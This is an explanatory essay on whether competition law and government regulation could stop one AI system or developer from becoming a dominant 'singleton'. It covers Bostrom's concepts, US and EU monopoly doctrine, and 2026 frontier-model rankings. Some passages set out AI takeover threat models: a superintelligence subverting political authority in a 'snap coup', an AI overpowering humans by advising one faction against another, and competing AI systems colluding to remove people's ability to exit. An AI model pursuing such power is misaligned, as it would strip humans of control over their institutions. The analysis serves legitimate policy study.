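# Could antitrust and government regulation prevent a single dominant machine intelligence?

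## What a single dominant machine intelligence would be, and how one could arise

Governments use competition law, which Americans call antitrust, to keep companies from suppressing their rivals. It developed in the age of railways and oil, and governments later applied it to computers, telephones and internet search. The question here is whether competition law, alone or combined with regulation and state ownership, could stop one artificial intelligence (AI) system, or the organisation that runs it, from gaining a lasting and overwhelming lead over all others. In 2003, the computer scientist Bill Hibbard and the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky were already arguing about government regulation of AI.

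People answer this question differently partly because they expect different things of the technology. Someone who expects AI to improve gradually, in the hands of many companies, sees an industry with high stakes but familiar problems. Someone who expects a leading system to improve itself within weeks doubts that any court could hear the case in time. People also disagree about aims, because one dominant system would pose different dangers from twenty comparable ones, and not everyone fears the single system more.

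### Singleton and decisive strategic advantage

The philosopher Nick Bostrom (2005), in *What is a Singleton?*, gave this outcome its usual name, "singleton", which means a world order with a single decision-making agency at the highest level. That agency can prevent any threat, internal or external, to its existence and supremacy, and can control the major features of its domain, such as taxation and the allocation of territory.

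Bostrom's examples of a singleton include a democratic world republic, a world dictatorship, and a superintelligent machine (one far more capable than people at nearly all mental work) that no other entity could threaten. Even a moral code could qualify, if it spread everywhere and everyone who followed it had reason to enforce it. A singleton may contain many different agents who pursue their own goals, as a liberal state does. A machine singleton might be barely noticeable in daily life and do no more than guarantee security in the background. The teaching page *What is an AI singleton?* defines the term more narrowly, as an AI with decisive and lasting power over all other AIs and all humans.

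Bostrom's 2014 book *Superintelligence* added a related term, decisive strategic advantage. Katja Grace (2014), in *Superintelligence 7*, part of an online reading group on the book, gives his definition as "a level of technological and other advantages sufficient for complete world domination". The holder of such an advantage could use it to form a singleton, but could also choose not to. Bostrom thinks a superintelligence would be more likely than a human group to form one. A participant in the discussion under Grace's post connected this with risk aversion, arguing that a government facing even odds of supremacy and destruction would probably not gamble, while a machine with different values might.

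### Market share, capability and unchecked power

Much of the argument about AI monopolies fails to distinguish between a large market share, a lead in capability, and power that nobody can check. For example, *The End of the Foundation Model Era* (2026) describes a "singleton fallacy", the belief that one company would build artificial general intelligence (AGI, an AI able to plan and carry out complex tasks across many fields), price out its competitors and sell access to everyone else. It argues that the industry has instead become more distributed and competitive. That may well be true of the market, but a competitive market this year is weak evidence about whether some developer could later gain the power to shut its competitors down, which is what Bostrom means by "singleton".

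The three do not always occur together. A company might sell nine-tenths of all AI subscriptions because it has the best-known brand, even if its model is no better than its rivals'. A laboratory might have a far better system but no customers, and so no market share. Grace points out that AI could surpass the rest of humanity's combined efforts without any AI holding a decisive strategic advantage, because copies of the same system may have different owners and so not act as a unit.

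A dominant seller may still be under government control. Bostrom (2025) observes in *Open Global Investment as a Governance Model for AGI* that private companies build most advanced American weapons, yet the US government directs them closely. The government is their main buyer, grants or refuses security clearances, places its own staff in their plants, and can compel them to put its orders first. A company with a monopoly on advanced AI might be controlled in the same way.

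The worry is that sufficiently advanced AI would make such controls ineffective. According to *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (2025), the holder of a decisive strategic advantage could forcibly stop every other AI programme, and whoever controls a superintelligence could subvert any existing political or military authority in a "snap coup". Such power need not operate through a market. Grace's readers debated whether the Spanish conquests of Mexico and Peru show how a few hundred men with better technology can overcome an empire. Critics replied that disease and large numbers of local allies accounted for much of the Spanish success. One participant, Daniel Kokotajlo, thought this strengthened the comparison with AI, since an AI might also win by advising one human faction against another.

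### What competition law covers

Competition law deals with agreements between companies, the conduct of a single powerful company, and mergers. The American and European rules line up closely.

| | United States | European Union |
|---|---|---|
| Agreements between companies | Sherman Act (1890), section 1 | Treaty on the Functioning of the European Union, Article 101 |
| Conduct of one powerful company | Sherman Act, section 2 | The same treaty, Article 102 |
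| Mergers and acquisitions | Clayton Act (1914), section 7 | Merger Regulation (2004) |

The rules on agreements prohibit price-fixing and other deals by which rivals stop competing. Under American law, a single company commits monopolization if it gains or keeps monopoly power (the power to control prices or exclude competition in a defined market) through exclusionary conduct rather than a better product. European law allows a company to hold a dominant position but not to abuse it. Section 7 of the Clayton Act, the American merger law, forbids acquisitions that may substantially lessen competition, so an authority can object before any harm has occurred.

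In the United States, the Antitrust Division of the Department of Justice and the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) both enforce federal antitrust law. The FTC also enforces its own 1914 statute against unfair methods of competition. State attorneys general and private parties can also sue. A US agency normally has to persuade a judge to block a merger or break up a company. In the EU, the European Commission makes the decision itself, and the company can then appeal to the EU's courts. National authorities also apply Articles 101 and 102.

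All of this law concerns competition in markets. It has no category for an organisation that threatens to overpower the state.

### Five routes to dominance

A developer could become dominant through its own growth, without buying competitors. Recursive self-improvement is the use of AI systems to build more capable successors, which then do the same. If each round goes faster than the last, a small head start can become a very large one. In Grace's summary of Bostrom, a project that starts just behind the leader may still be far inferior when the leader reaches superintelligence. A ban on acquisitions would not stop the leading laboratory from using its best model to build the next one and pulling ahead this way. There would be no merger to review, and section 2 of the Sherman Act does not punish a company for having a better product.

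Paul Christiano, an AI alignment researcher who contributed a dissenting note to Grace's post, doubted that this route is likely. He argued that new technologies usually spread because their owners earn most by selling or leasing them widely, and that a small group that keeps its invention to itself does further research more slowly than the rest of the world. A team with a billion-dollar budget would need roughly a 10,000-fold jump in productivity to outcompete everyone else. Another participant objected that a project need not outproduce the whole economy if it can overpower the armies, or steal faster than the economy grows. Christiano answered that a thousandfold gain would still leave the team smaller than the world's militaries, and that governments were more likely to seize a dominant firm's assets than to be robbed by it.

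But Christiano's multiplier depends on the budget, and budgets have grown. Bostrom's 2025 paper describes capital requirements for leading AI firms as soaring into the hundreds of billions of dollars. A firm that spends a hundred billion would need a hundredfold gain instead of a 10,000-fold one to reach the same total. The other half of his case, that technology spreads, does not depend on the budget.

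Buying rivals is a more familiar path. In one version of the governance model in Bostrom's 2025 paper, a publicly traded "AGI Corp" acquires its competitors and merges them into its own effort. Official favour gives it cheap capital, and the US government agrees to waive antitrust enforcement. He presents this as an option governments might choose. If they instead enforced merger law and blocked a purchase, the buyer might still hire the target's key researchers and license its technology, leaving a company that exists but has little left. This arrangement is known as an acqui-hire.

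A leader could also shut rivals out, for example by tying up the supply of advanced chips through exclusive contracts, which a judge can end under section 2. But a government can exclude rivals more thoroughly than any contract can. Bostrom describes a law that makes it illegal to run an AGI project without a licence, which only one company receives, and regulations that restrict competitors' access to chips. Section 2 gives a judge no power over an Act of Congress that creates an exclusive licence.

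Rivals might instead combine by agreement, pooling their models or dividing the field between them until they act as one. Section 1 of the Sherman Act and Article 101 TFEU address such agreements directly, and may also apply to an agreement to slow down for safety. But companies barred from making these agreements can sometimes merge. Six American makers of iron pipe did so in the late 1890s, soon after a federal court ordered them to end their cartel.

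Finally, a state could build the dominant system itself or take over the companies closest to it. According to Grace's summary, large powers that foresee an intelligence explosion (runaway self-improvement) may want to monitor the developers or take control of them, and a big project is easier to watch than a small one designed for secrecy. Competition law would do little to prevent a takeover. If a court split the leading laboratory into three companies, a government could still nationalize all three and put them under one command.

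### Whether monopoly is the danger

If advanced AI threatens the world only when one system or one owner has no equal, then any rule that preserves competitors reduces the danger. Antitrust law would therefore be a safety measure, even though it wasn't written for that purpose.

*Some economics of artificial superintelligence* (2025) offers a formal argument for part of this view. Its model includes an artificial superintelligence so strong that humans gain nothing by trying to punish it, but it lets them leave for another one's territory. Humans who stay lose an amount *H* in every period. Humans who flee lose *H* once and then *f* in each later period, where δ, a number between 0 and 1, is the weight they give to the next period relative to the present one. They flee when

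−*H* − *f*δ/(1 − δ) ≥ −*H*/(1 − δ),

which simplifies to *H* ≥ *f*. The discount factor drops out, so the decision depends only on whether life elsewhere is less bad. Rival superintelligences then have a reason to offer a lower *f*, and a local ruler that wants to keep its population must take less. The paper calls this a "market for theft".

The result holds only if there is somewhere to flee to. Bostrom made the same point informally in 2005. When a single state goes bad, people can emigrate, and other states can overtake it, invade it or serve as a model for reformers. A bad singleton allows none of these protections, so, he wrote, a whole civilisation goes bad. It might also last forever, if surveillance and similar technologies let it suppress every challenge from within. The model adds a reason to act early, because if humans cannot usefully punish a superintelligence, they cannot fine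 it or break it up either.

Competition between AI systems does not guarantee that humans will keep the ability to exit. The systems might agree among themselves to remove it, or systems built on similar designs might share a fault and fail together. An AI could also wreck civilisation without being able to rule it, so a catastrophe does not require anyone to hold a decisive strategic advantage. *What is an AI singleton?* notes that giving more people access to a dangerous capability makes it likelier that one of them will use it to do harm, while tight control raises the risk of abuse by those in charge. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (Grey and Segerie, 2025) treats concentrated power as one risk among many, alongside engineered pathogens, cyberattacks and systems that pursue goals nobody intended. Most of these could arise in a market with many competitors. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026)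 regards neither concentration nor wide diffusion as automatically safe, and says that anyone who claims concentration would cause a catastrophe must also explain why the available means of correction would fail.

Bostrom holds that a singleton could be good, bad or neutral, and in 2005 he thought it more likely than not that one would eventually form. A good one could end arms races and solve other coordination problems that many independent powers may be unable to solve. A singleton formed before superintelligence exists might share the benefits more fairly than a small group that got superintelligence first and took them for itself. He added that attempts to prevent a singleton can also have drawbacks and risks.

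In his 2025 paper he takes no side on whether one AGI company would be better than several, but he gives a practical case against competition. A leading developer may need to pause at some critical level of capability while its staff test further safeguards. If rivals are close behind, a pause could let a less scrupulous developer take the lead, so a rule that keeps rivals close also makes pausing riskier. This argument is strongest where nothing else can slow the whole field, because a limit that bound every developer would allow the same pause without a monopoly.

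## How concentrated frontier AI is, and when a lead grows

Several companies build frontier AI, the most capable general-purpose systems at a given time, and in the second half of 2026 the best models on sale were close in capability. That may not last. If AI is an industry where one supplier eventually serves everyone, rivals will drop out over several years. A lead of a few months could become very large long before that if AI systems begin to speed up their own development.

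### Who is ahead, and for how long

The research institute Epoch AI combines each model's results on many benchmarks, or standard tests, into one score, the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI). OpenAI's GPT-4 had the highest score for about a year after its release in March 2023. The next-longest lead, by OpenAI's o1, lasted a little over three months. Anthropic's Claude 3 Opus overtook GPT-4 in February 2024, and from then until mid-2026 the lead changed hands 17 times and lasted a median of about seven weeks, The Decoder reported.

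But the lead passes between companies less often than every seven weeks, because many of those changes were one company replacing its own model. Of the 13 models that set a record on Epoch AI's index between September 2024 and June 2026, OpenAI made ten, Google DeepMind two and Anthropic one. Going by release dates, OpenAI held first place for all but about six weeks of the 21 months before Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 took it on 9 June 2026. Google held it twice, for 16 and 23 days.

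OpenAI was sometimes well ahead during that run. In December 2024 o1 scored 142.7, against 135.2 for the best rival model, and in April 2026 GPT-5.5 Pro scored 161.7, against 155.9 for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.7. Epoch AI finds that the top score has risen by about 14 points a year since September 2024, so those leads equaled roughly six and five months of progress. Rivals closed them sooner: Google passed o1 after three and a half months, and Anthropic passed GPT-5.5 Pro after less than seven weeks. When the gap is a point or so, the scores are too imprecise to show who leads. Epoch AI also recalculates the index as new results arrive, which can shift the scores of old models. GPT-5.5 Pro leads Fable 5 by 161.3 to 161.0 in one edition of its table, but Fable 5 leads by 162.5 to 161.7 in a later one.

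Another ranking put the leaders close together in the second half of 2026. In July the testing firm Artificial Analysis (2026) had models from three companies within three points at the top of its index: Anthropic's Fable 5, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, and Kimi K3 from the Chinese company Moonshot. Six laboratories had a model above 50 points, up from two in early June. By September OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra had drawn level with Anthropic's best model. In November Fable 5.2 passed Google's Gemini 4 Carbon to take first place with 65 points, according to PYMNTS's *Anthropic's Claude Tops AI Rankings as OpenAI Limits Cyber Model*. A few days later OpenAI's new GPT-6.2 Astra took second, ahead of Gemini 4 Carbon on 60, according to Artificial Analysis' *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (2026).

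How models rank also depends on the test. *Evaluating Recent Model Releases on GDPx* (Kan, Megalaa and colleagues, 2026) puts GPT-6.2 Astra first on 206 tasks from fields such as chip design, law and biology. On a test of business workflows, Gemini 4 Carbon beat Fable 5.2 by 53.9% to 51.4%, according to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic's new Claude Fable and Mythos models deliver momentum ahead of IPO*.

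Public rankings mostly cover models on general sale, and developers now restrict access to some of their strongest versions. OpenAI offers GPT-6 Cyber only to approved security customers. During testing, the model found 81 previously unknown high-severity flaws in the Firefox browser. Anthropic sells Fable 5.2 with strong safeguards against misuse, but organisations must apply for Mythos 5.2, which is the same underlying model. A laboratory on the way to a decisive strategic advantage might keep its best system entirely to itself, in which case its public ranking would understate its lead.

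### How far behind the followers are

An open-weight model is one whose weights, the numbers learned in training, anyone may download and run. Such models matter here because others could still run them if the leading company stopped selling to anyone. *Open models lag state-of-the-art closed models by 4 months* (Edwards and Emberson, 2026) found that the best open-weight models had trailed the best closed ones by an average of four months since January 2026. An October 2025 estimate put the lag at three months.

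They also give the average gap as eight ECI points, which suggests a longer delay of roughly seven months at 14 points a year. Individual models fit both figures. DeepSeek-V4-Pro, an open-weight model released in April 2026, scored about the same as GPT-5 had eight and a half months earlier. Kimi K3, also open-weight, reached a level in July 2026 that a closed model had first passed a little over four months earlier. So four to eight months is a reasonable range. The true lag may be longer, because developers can tune models to do well on benchmarks, a possibility Epoch AI mentions for open-weight models in particular.

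Followers also use less compute, the processing power used to train and run a model. Epoch AI estimates that DeepSeek-V4-Pro took about a seventh of the training compute of GPT-5. Its estimate for Grok 4, from Elon Musk's company xAI, is nearly eight times its GPT-5 figure, yet Grok 4 scored three points lower than GPT-5. Epoch labels both the GPT-5 and Grok 4 figures speculative. If these estimates are even roughly right, a developer cannot secure the lead just by using more training compute than everyone else.

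### Whether AI is a natural monopoly

Economists speak of a natural monopoly when one firm can supply a whole market more cheaply than two firms could. For any way of splitting an output between two firms into *Q*₁ and *Q*₂,

cost(*Q*₁ + *Q*₂) < cost(*Q*₁) + cost(*Q*₂).

Railways were the classic example in the nineteenth century. Building a second line beside the first is expensive, and the money is wasted if the first could have carried all the traffic.

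The legal scholars Tejas Narechania and Ganesh Sitaraman argue that AI shares these features. Training a leading model is expensive, but answering one more question is cheap, so the average cost per answer falls as a company gains customers. The first company in a market also gets recent, relevant data from real customers before any competitor does. It uses that data to improve its model, which attracts more users and brings in more data. They add that chip suppliers and cloud providers may be monopolists too. They want governments to act early, for example by regulating prices, financing competitors or building a public alternative, because an established monopolist could more easily resist regulation.

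Crane (2024), in *Antitrust After the Coming Wave*, expects extreme concentration across much of the economy. He thinks AI, robotics and related technologies can grow to almost any scale, so a few "megafirms" will dominate. He also expects companies to get better at colluding and excluding rivals faster than authorities get better at catching them, until antitrust law stops working. Governments would then have to regulate the goals of the megafirms' AI systems. Crane calls his forecast speculative and gives it a horizon of years or decades. If no authority could stop the megafirms from colluding, they might act like a singleton.

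Goldstein and Salib (2026) reject the diagnosis in *AI Is not a Natural Monopoly*. They argue that followers catch up cheaply, user data no longer drives progress, and moderate market power encourages innovation.

**Fast following.** Training the world's best model is very expensive, but matching it some months later costs far less. One reason is that better methods halve the cost of reaching a given level of performance about every eight months. Another is that performance rises slowly with compute. If doubling performance takes a thousand times more compute, a company with a tenth of the leader's compute still gets about 79% of the leader's performance. Goldstein and Salib's main example is DeepSeek's V3, which outperformed GPT-4 and cost just over $5 million to train, against more than $100 million for GPT-4. Critics objected that the $5 million excludes the cost of the research behind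 the model. Goldstein and Salib reply that OpenAI had research costs too, and that anyone can now copy the result at the lower price.

The evidence supports fast following, but less strongly than they suggest. They say that DeepSeek overtook GPT-4 within a year, but the release dates in Epoch AI's table are 21 months apart. A cost that halves every eight months is still at about 60% of its original level after six months, so catching up that quickly would still be expensive. DeepSeek-V4-Pro did much better than that, matching GPT-5 with a seventh of the compute. Some of the difference may come from errors in the estimates, and some may come from imitation, since a follower can study the leader's product and train its own model on the answers. Followers would lose that advantage if the leader stopped selling its best system.

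Goldstein and Salib also argue that training costs are small compared with the market. In their example, a company spends $1 billion on training and $5 billion on answering users' questions, and takes in more than $10 billion. If a second company trained its own model and split the customers, the industry's total costs would rise from $6 billion to $7 billion. Strictly, this is still a natural monopoly, because one company could do the work for less. But the waste in this example is modest, and it shrinks as training gets cheaper.

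But staying in front costs much more than one training run. According to reports cited by Goldstein and Salib, OpenAI's annualised revenue was above $25 billion in March 2026, and Anthropic was narrowing the gap. The month before, OpenAI had raised $110 billion from investors and Anthropic $30 billion. Goldstein and Salib acknowledge that the frontier companies run large losses, which they attribute mainly to investment in research and growth. If staying in front requires that investment, few other companies can afford it, however cheap it becomes to copy last year's model. On the other hand, OpenAI and Anthropic overtook Google, which looked like the obvious future monopolist in 2017, when it had money, data centres and the transformer, the design behind today's language models.

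**User data.** Until late 2024, companies improved their models mostly by training them on more and more human-written text. Much of the progress now comes from reinforcement learning. The model attempts hard problems whose answers a computer can check, and training strengthens whatever led to correct answers. The scarce input is good problems and virtual environments, which engineers can build without many users. Goldstein and Salib add that too much training on users' preferences can make a model worse, as when OpenAI's GPT-4o became excessively flattering. They concede that user data could matter again if models have to learn practical trades by watching and directing people at work.

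This weakens the comparison with social networks, but it doesn't affect another feedback loop. If a model can write good training problems, build training environments and run experiments, then a better model helps its developer make the next one. The benefit stays inside the company and doesn't depend on customers.

**Market power and innovation.** The economists Philippe Aghion and Peter Howitt, who shared a 2025 Nobel Prize for their work on growth, found that companies innovate most under moderate competition, which pushes them to improve but still lets them profit from their inventions. Goldstein and Salib think AI may be near that point. The roughly four leading companies can charge more for a while, but followers soon compete away the extra profit. So the best policy for now, even towards a natural monopoly, might be to do nothing.

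Prices in 2026 fit this picture fairly well. Goldstein and Salib treat GPT-5's low price as a sign of competition. In August 2025 it cost $1.25 per million input tokens (the fragments of text a model reads), an eighth of what its less capable predecessor o3 had cost. The newest models have since become more expensive, and in November 2026 GPT-6.2 Astra and Fable 5.2 both cost $8. Yet the smaller GPT-6.2 Sol, at $2, matched September's GPT-6 Astra for about 15% of the cost per task, although both models are OpenAI's.

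This third feature is the weakest of the three as an argument about singletons. It concerns prices and quality for consumers, and the temporary profits that reward an inventor also pay for the inventor's next lead. Goldstein and Salib describe a possible 2045 in which four AI companies have automated about 6% of the global economy and each earn $10 trillion a year. Competition holds their profit margins to around 1%, so none has market power, but they still call the companies immensely powerful. Goldstein and Salib also limit their case to general-purpose models and agree that the markets for chips and cloud computing look substantially more concentrated. A company or state that controlled those supplies could hold back every model developer at once.

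### When a lead grows

A simple growth law shows how a small lead can stay small or become enormous. Let *C* be a laboratory's capability, measured on some scale where doubling means something, and suppose that

d*C*/d*t* = *kC*¹⁺ᵇ.

The constant *k* sets the pace, and *b* determines how present capability affects further progress. Dividing both sides by *C* gives the proportional growth rate, *kC*ᵇ. When *b* is 0, this rate is constant and capability has a fixed doubling time. Each doubling takes less time than the last when *b* is above 0, and more when it is below 0.

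Now take two laboratories on the same curve, with the follower a fixed time τ behind. The leader has capability *C*(*t*) and the follower has *C*(*t* − τ). The ratio between them grows at the proportional rate

*kC*(*t*)ᵇ − *kC*(*t* − τ)ᵇ.

Because the leader's capability is larger, this is positive when *b* is above 0, zero when *b* is 0 and negative when *b* is below 0. So the ratio grows, stays constant or shrinks, even though the follower is always exactly τ behind.

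When *b* is 1, capability would become infinite on a definite date. Real growth would reach some limit first, but a lead can still grow quickly as that date approaches. If the leader is *s* months from the date and a follower is four months behind the leader, the leader's capability is (*s* + 4)/*s* times the follower's. That ratio is 1.33 with a year to go, 2 with four months to go, and 5 with one month to go.

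Whether the follower can also speed up matters as much as the leader's own acceleration. Suppose capability doubles every four months and the leader is four months ahead, which makes it twice as capable as the follower. The leader's doubling time then falls to two months. The table starts the follower at a capability of 1 and compares two cases. In one, the follower never speeds up. In the other, it speeds up four months later, when it reaches the capability the leader had when it sped up.

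| Months since the leader sped up | Leader | Follower that never speeds up | Ratio | Follower that speeds up at month 4 | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2 | 1 | 2 | 1 | 2 |
| 4 | 8 | 2 | 4 | 2 | 4 |
| 8 | 32 | 4 | 8 | 8 | 4 |
| 12 | 128 | 8 | 16 | 32 | 4 |

After a year the leader is 16 times as capable as a follower that could not learn the faster method, but only four times as capable as one that could. A leader therefore gains a great deal by stopping others from following, through secrecy, exclusive supply contracts or a licence that nobody else holds.

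The same equation can be applied to several countries of different sizes that grow separately. If *b* is above 0 and the same for all of them, the largest country has the highest growth rate and would in time produce more than all the others combined. If *b* is 0, their shares of the total do not change. The calculation assumes that the benefits stay within each country, and Christiano's argument that new technologies usually spread counts against that assumption.

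The model omits imitation and leaks. Researchers change employers and publish their methods, and a thief who stole an AI system's weights and had enough chips to run them could erase a lead overnight. The model also omits limits on compute. An AI system might produce research ideas a hundred times faster than people, but if each idea needs weeks of testing on scarce chips, progress would speed up much less. That would lower *b* for everyone, unless the leader had bought most of the chips.

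A 16-fold lead in capability also does not make a laboratory 16 times as powerful. JS Denain and Anson Ho of Epoch AI make a related point in an essay summarised in *The Epoch Brief* (2026). They argue that predictions that automated research will soon transform the world often rest on AI capability alone and ignore how hard the predicted technologies are to build. A laboratory with a superb weapon design would still need materials, factories and time for tests, and other people might notice these preparations.

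### Whether AI is already speeding up AI research

The index of leading models has risen at a steady rate since late 2024, whereas it might be expected to rise faster over time if AI systems were already accelerating their own development. Epoch AI describes the rise as linear. The top score rose by about 15 points a year from OpenAI's o1-mini in September 2024 to GPT-5 in August 2025, and at about the same rate from GPT-5 to Fable 5 in June 2026.

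An earlier jump in the pace of progress came with the first reasoning models in September 2024. The frontier has gained about 14 points a year since then, while models that do not reason at length before answering have gained about 6. The jump followed a new way of training models, and the pace then held steady. A feedback loop would have increased the pace repeatedly.

A straight line implies different values of *b* depending on what an ECI point measures. If each point is a fixed percentage gain in capability, the line means exponential growth, *b* is about 0, and a four-month lead stays the same size. If each point is a fixed amount of capability, *b* is −1 and leads shrink in relative terms. Neither reading gives a *b* above 0. But AI companies have also been spending much more money. If research is getting harder, AI assistance and larger budgets might both be needed just to keep the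 line straight, and their effects could not be separated using the index.

The evidence for acceleration comes largely from what the newest systems can do. Hindustan Times reports Anthropic's account of an engineer who gave Fable 5.2 an empty folder and asked for a prototype operating system. The model coordinated more than 1,000 copies of itself as subagents for eight days and produced a system that starts up on a laptop, with its own drivers, file storage and login screen. On a test of long programming tasks, Fable 5.2 scored 69.9%, up from 56.3% for Fable 5.1. Most AI research involves a lot of programming, so gains like these should save researchers time. But there are many published examples of operating systems, and the account comes from the company that sells the model.

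Independent tests on real work are less favourable. In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, Hong (2026), a researcher at Epoch AI, gave six models tasks from the institute's daily work. None of them, including the two models at the top of the institute's index, met the standard it expects of an employee. Kan and colleagues, whose benchmark has a category for recursive self-improvement, found GPT-6.2 Astra best overall but bad at software engineering. Such uneven ability would slow a feedback loop, because people would still have to do the steps the model does badly, and those steps would limit the loop's speed.

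A stronger test would check whether successive models built with similar staff and compute each took less time than the one before. Only the developers have the records for that. Outsiders can't test a model until it goes on sale. If a laboratory's capability began doubling every two months instead of every four, and the laboratory kept its new system to itself for four months, that capability would grow another fourfold before anyone else could test the system.

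## What monopoly law forbids and what it permits

A competition authority would struggle to bring a case over an AI system that its developer never sells, because American and European monopoly law applies only to conduct that affects a market.

### How a section 2 case works

Section 2 of the Sherman Act makes it an offence to monopolize, or to attempt or conspire to monopolize, any part of interstate or foreign trade. The Act does not define "monopolize", so judges have had to. A plaintiff must define a market and show that the defendant has monopoly power in it and gained or kept that power through exclusionary conduct. The defendant may then offer a justification, such as a better or cheaper product, and the court weighs it against the harm.

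Economists often define a market by imagining one company that sells everything in it, and asking whether that company could profitably raise its prices by about 5%. Suppose an AI subscription costs $20 a month and each subscriber costs $4 to serve. A hundred subscribers then bring in $1,600 above that cost. At $21 each subscriber brings in $17, so the seller loses money on the change if six or more of the hundred leave. In general, a price rise of *t* with a profit margin of *m* (both as fractions of the old price) stops paying once the share of customers lost exceeds

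*t*/(*t* + *m*).

If more customers than that would leave, the proposed market is too narrow, and the economist adds the products they would switch to. The test can mislead when the defendant already charges a monopoly price, because customers may then be about to switch to poor substitutes. The European Commission's *Guidelines on the application of Article 102* (2026) warn of this mistake. It is known as the cellophane fallacy, after a 1956 case in which the US Supreme Court put cellophane in the same market as other flexible wrappings.

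Even the possible market definitions for AI are unsettled. Berin, Suzor and Cerione, in *Can American Antitrust Law Keep Up With Artificial Intelligence?*, ask whether courts will treat models, chips and cloud services as separate markets or as one. How a court defines the market can decide a case, as it did for the Aluminum Company of America (Alcoa) in 1945.

Alcoa was the only American producer of new aluminium ingot. Its market share was about 33%, 64% or 90%, depending on whether you count recycled metal and the ingot that Alcoa made into its own products. Judge Learned Hand's appeals court made the final decision because too few Supreme Court justices could hear the case. Hand left out recycled metal and counted Alcoa's own use, which gave the 90% figure. He wrote that 90% was enough for a monopoly, that 60 or 64% was doubtful, and that 33% was certainly not enough.

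Hand also wrote that a successful competitor "must not be turned upon when he wins". He nevertheless ruled against Alcoa because it had repeatedly expanded its capacity ahead of demand, leaving no room for newcomers. Under that reasoning, a company could break the law by growing energetically.

The Supreme Court set out a more permissive rule in *Grinnell* (1966). A company is guilty of monopolization if it has monopoly power and wilfully acquired or maintained it, but not if that power grew from "a superior product, business acumen, or historic accident". Grinnell controlled companies with 87% of the national market for accredited alarm services that monitor buildings from a central station. It lost because it had bought competitors, made restrictive agreements and used its pricing to keep rivals out.

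*Trinko* (2004) went further in the monopolist's favour. A New York law firm that used AT&T's telephone service sued Verizon, the owner of the local network, alleging that it filled rival telephone companies' orders late to drive away their customers. The Court rejected the claim. Justice Antonin Scalia wrote that possessing monopoly power and charging monopoly prices is lawful, and even "an important element of the free-market system", because the hope of such profits encourages innovation. He added that forcing a company to share what it has built could weaken that incentive, and that judges are poorly suited to set the terms of sharing.

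A company can also break section 2 before it has a monopoly. Attempted monopolization requires anticompetitive conduct, a specific intent to monopolize, and a dangerous probability of success. Courts can't judge that probability without first defining the market. A laboratory with 45% of AI sales might be liable for an attempt if it shut out competitors, but not if it only hoped to outgrow them.

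### Dominance in the European Union and California

Article 102 has no offence of attempted monopolization, but it applies at a lower market share than US law does. A share of 50% or more, held for a sustained period, is normally enough by itself to show dominance. The European Commission considers dominance generally unlikely below 40%, though still possible, for instance where customers depend on the company. The law firm Steptoe notes that 50% may be too little for a completed monopolization offence in the United States.

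A high share of sales is weaker evidence of dominance in young, fast-growing markets, where it may soon disappear, so the Commission may also look at research spending and patents. Its list of barriers that protect a dominant company includes a first-mover advantage, the ability to recruit and keep talent, and enough capital to buy innovators. A company can be dominant while losing money, so a laboratory that spends far more than it earns could still qualify.

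Under EU law, a dominant company has a "special responsibility" not to distort competition, so conduct that is lawful for a small company may be unlawful for it. According to White & Case's *European Commission softens its presumption-based approach in its final guidelines* (2026), abuse generally requires conduct that departs from competition on the merits and is capable of excluding rivals. The Commission need not prove that anyone was actually excluded. It presumes that exclusive dealing distorts competition unless the company shows otherwise. Article 102 also forbids excessive prices, which *Trinko* allows an American monopolist to charge.

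The guidelines took effect in October 2026 and are the Commission's first full guidance on exclusionary abuse. Abbott (2026), in *Competing Too Well*, objects that they give the Commission considerable discretion to decide when vigorous competition becomes unlawful exclusion. That discretion might help an authority facing a new kind of AI company, but it would also make the outcome hard to predict.

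California, where several leading AI companies are based, has a 1907 state antitrust law, the Cartwright Act, that covers agreements but does not prohibit monopolization by a single company. Paul, Weiss' *Proposed Expansion of California's Cartwright Act Passes Senate* (2026) reports that the legislature passed AB 1776, also called the COMPETE Act, on 30 August 2026 to fill that gap. The bill would prohibit monopolization and monopsonization, the equivalent offence for a buyer. The governor had until 30 September to sign it, veto it or let it become law without his signature, and it would apply from 1 January 2027.

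Late amendments weakened California's COMPETE Act. Only the state attorney general or a district attorney could sue over a single company's conduct, according to Morgan Lewis' *California Senate Strips Private Right of Action* (2026). The American Economic Liberties Project's *COMPETE Act Passes California Legislature Stripped of Its Teeth* objects that a monopolist could now defend harm in one market by pointing to benefits in another. The bill would still let California's attorney general sue under state law even if federal agencies chose not to act, but it would not make it illegal to be a monopoly.

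### A laboratory that keeps its AI to itself

Suppose an investor-funded laboratory trains a strong AI system on chips it bought in the ordinary way, then pulls ahead through recursive self-improvement. It sells no access to any of its systems, buys no competitor and signs no exclusive contract. After two years its private system is far ahead of anything on sale, and a competitor asks an American court to intervene.

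The competitor's lawyers would have trouble defining a market. They might propose "frontier AI systems", but the laboratory has sold none, so its share of sales is zero. Their best argument comes from *Alcoa*, where Hand counted the ingot that Alcoa used itself toward its market share, because products made from that ingot reduced demand for ingot from anyone else. The same reasoning might apply if the laboratory sold software or drugs that its AI had designed, but an AI that only designs its successor takes no customers from anyone.

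It would also be hard to show harm to competition, because the other developers are still selling their models and are better off than they would be if the laboratory entered the market. The laboratory may be putting them and everyone else in great danger, but section 2 gives a court no way to act on that danger.

There is also no obvious bad act. *Grinnell* protects growth through a superior product, and this laboratory has grown by building one. Hand's criticism of Alcoa for expanding ahead of demand comes closest to covering it, but later decisions went the other way. In 1979 the appeals court that had decided Alcoa held that Kodak did not have to tell competitors about its new camera and film before launching them. In 1980 the Federal Trade Commission dismissed a case against DuPont, which had used a cheaper process to expand its production of a white pigment ahead of demand. A claim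 of attempted monopolization would fail for the same reasons. It would fail even if the founders had written that they meant to dominate the world, because a plan to dominate is not itself exclusionary conduct.

European law is a little more open on the first of these points, because a company that refuses to share something it developed can face a case even if it has never sold it. The European Commission says that a potential or hypothetical market is enough if there are would-be buyers, and the world's best AI would have many. But if the company built it solely for its own use, the complainant must show that access is indispensable for competing in a downstream market and that the refusal could eliminate all effective competition there. A substitute normally defeats the claim, even if it is less advantageous, and competitors have one as long as they can train or buy models a few months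 behind the leader's.

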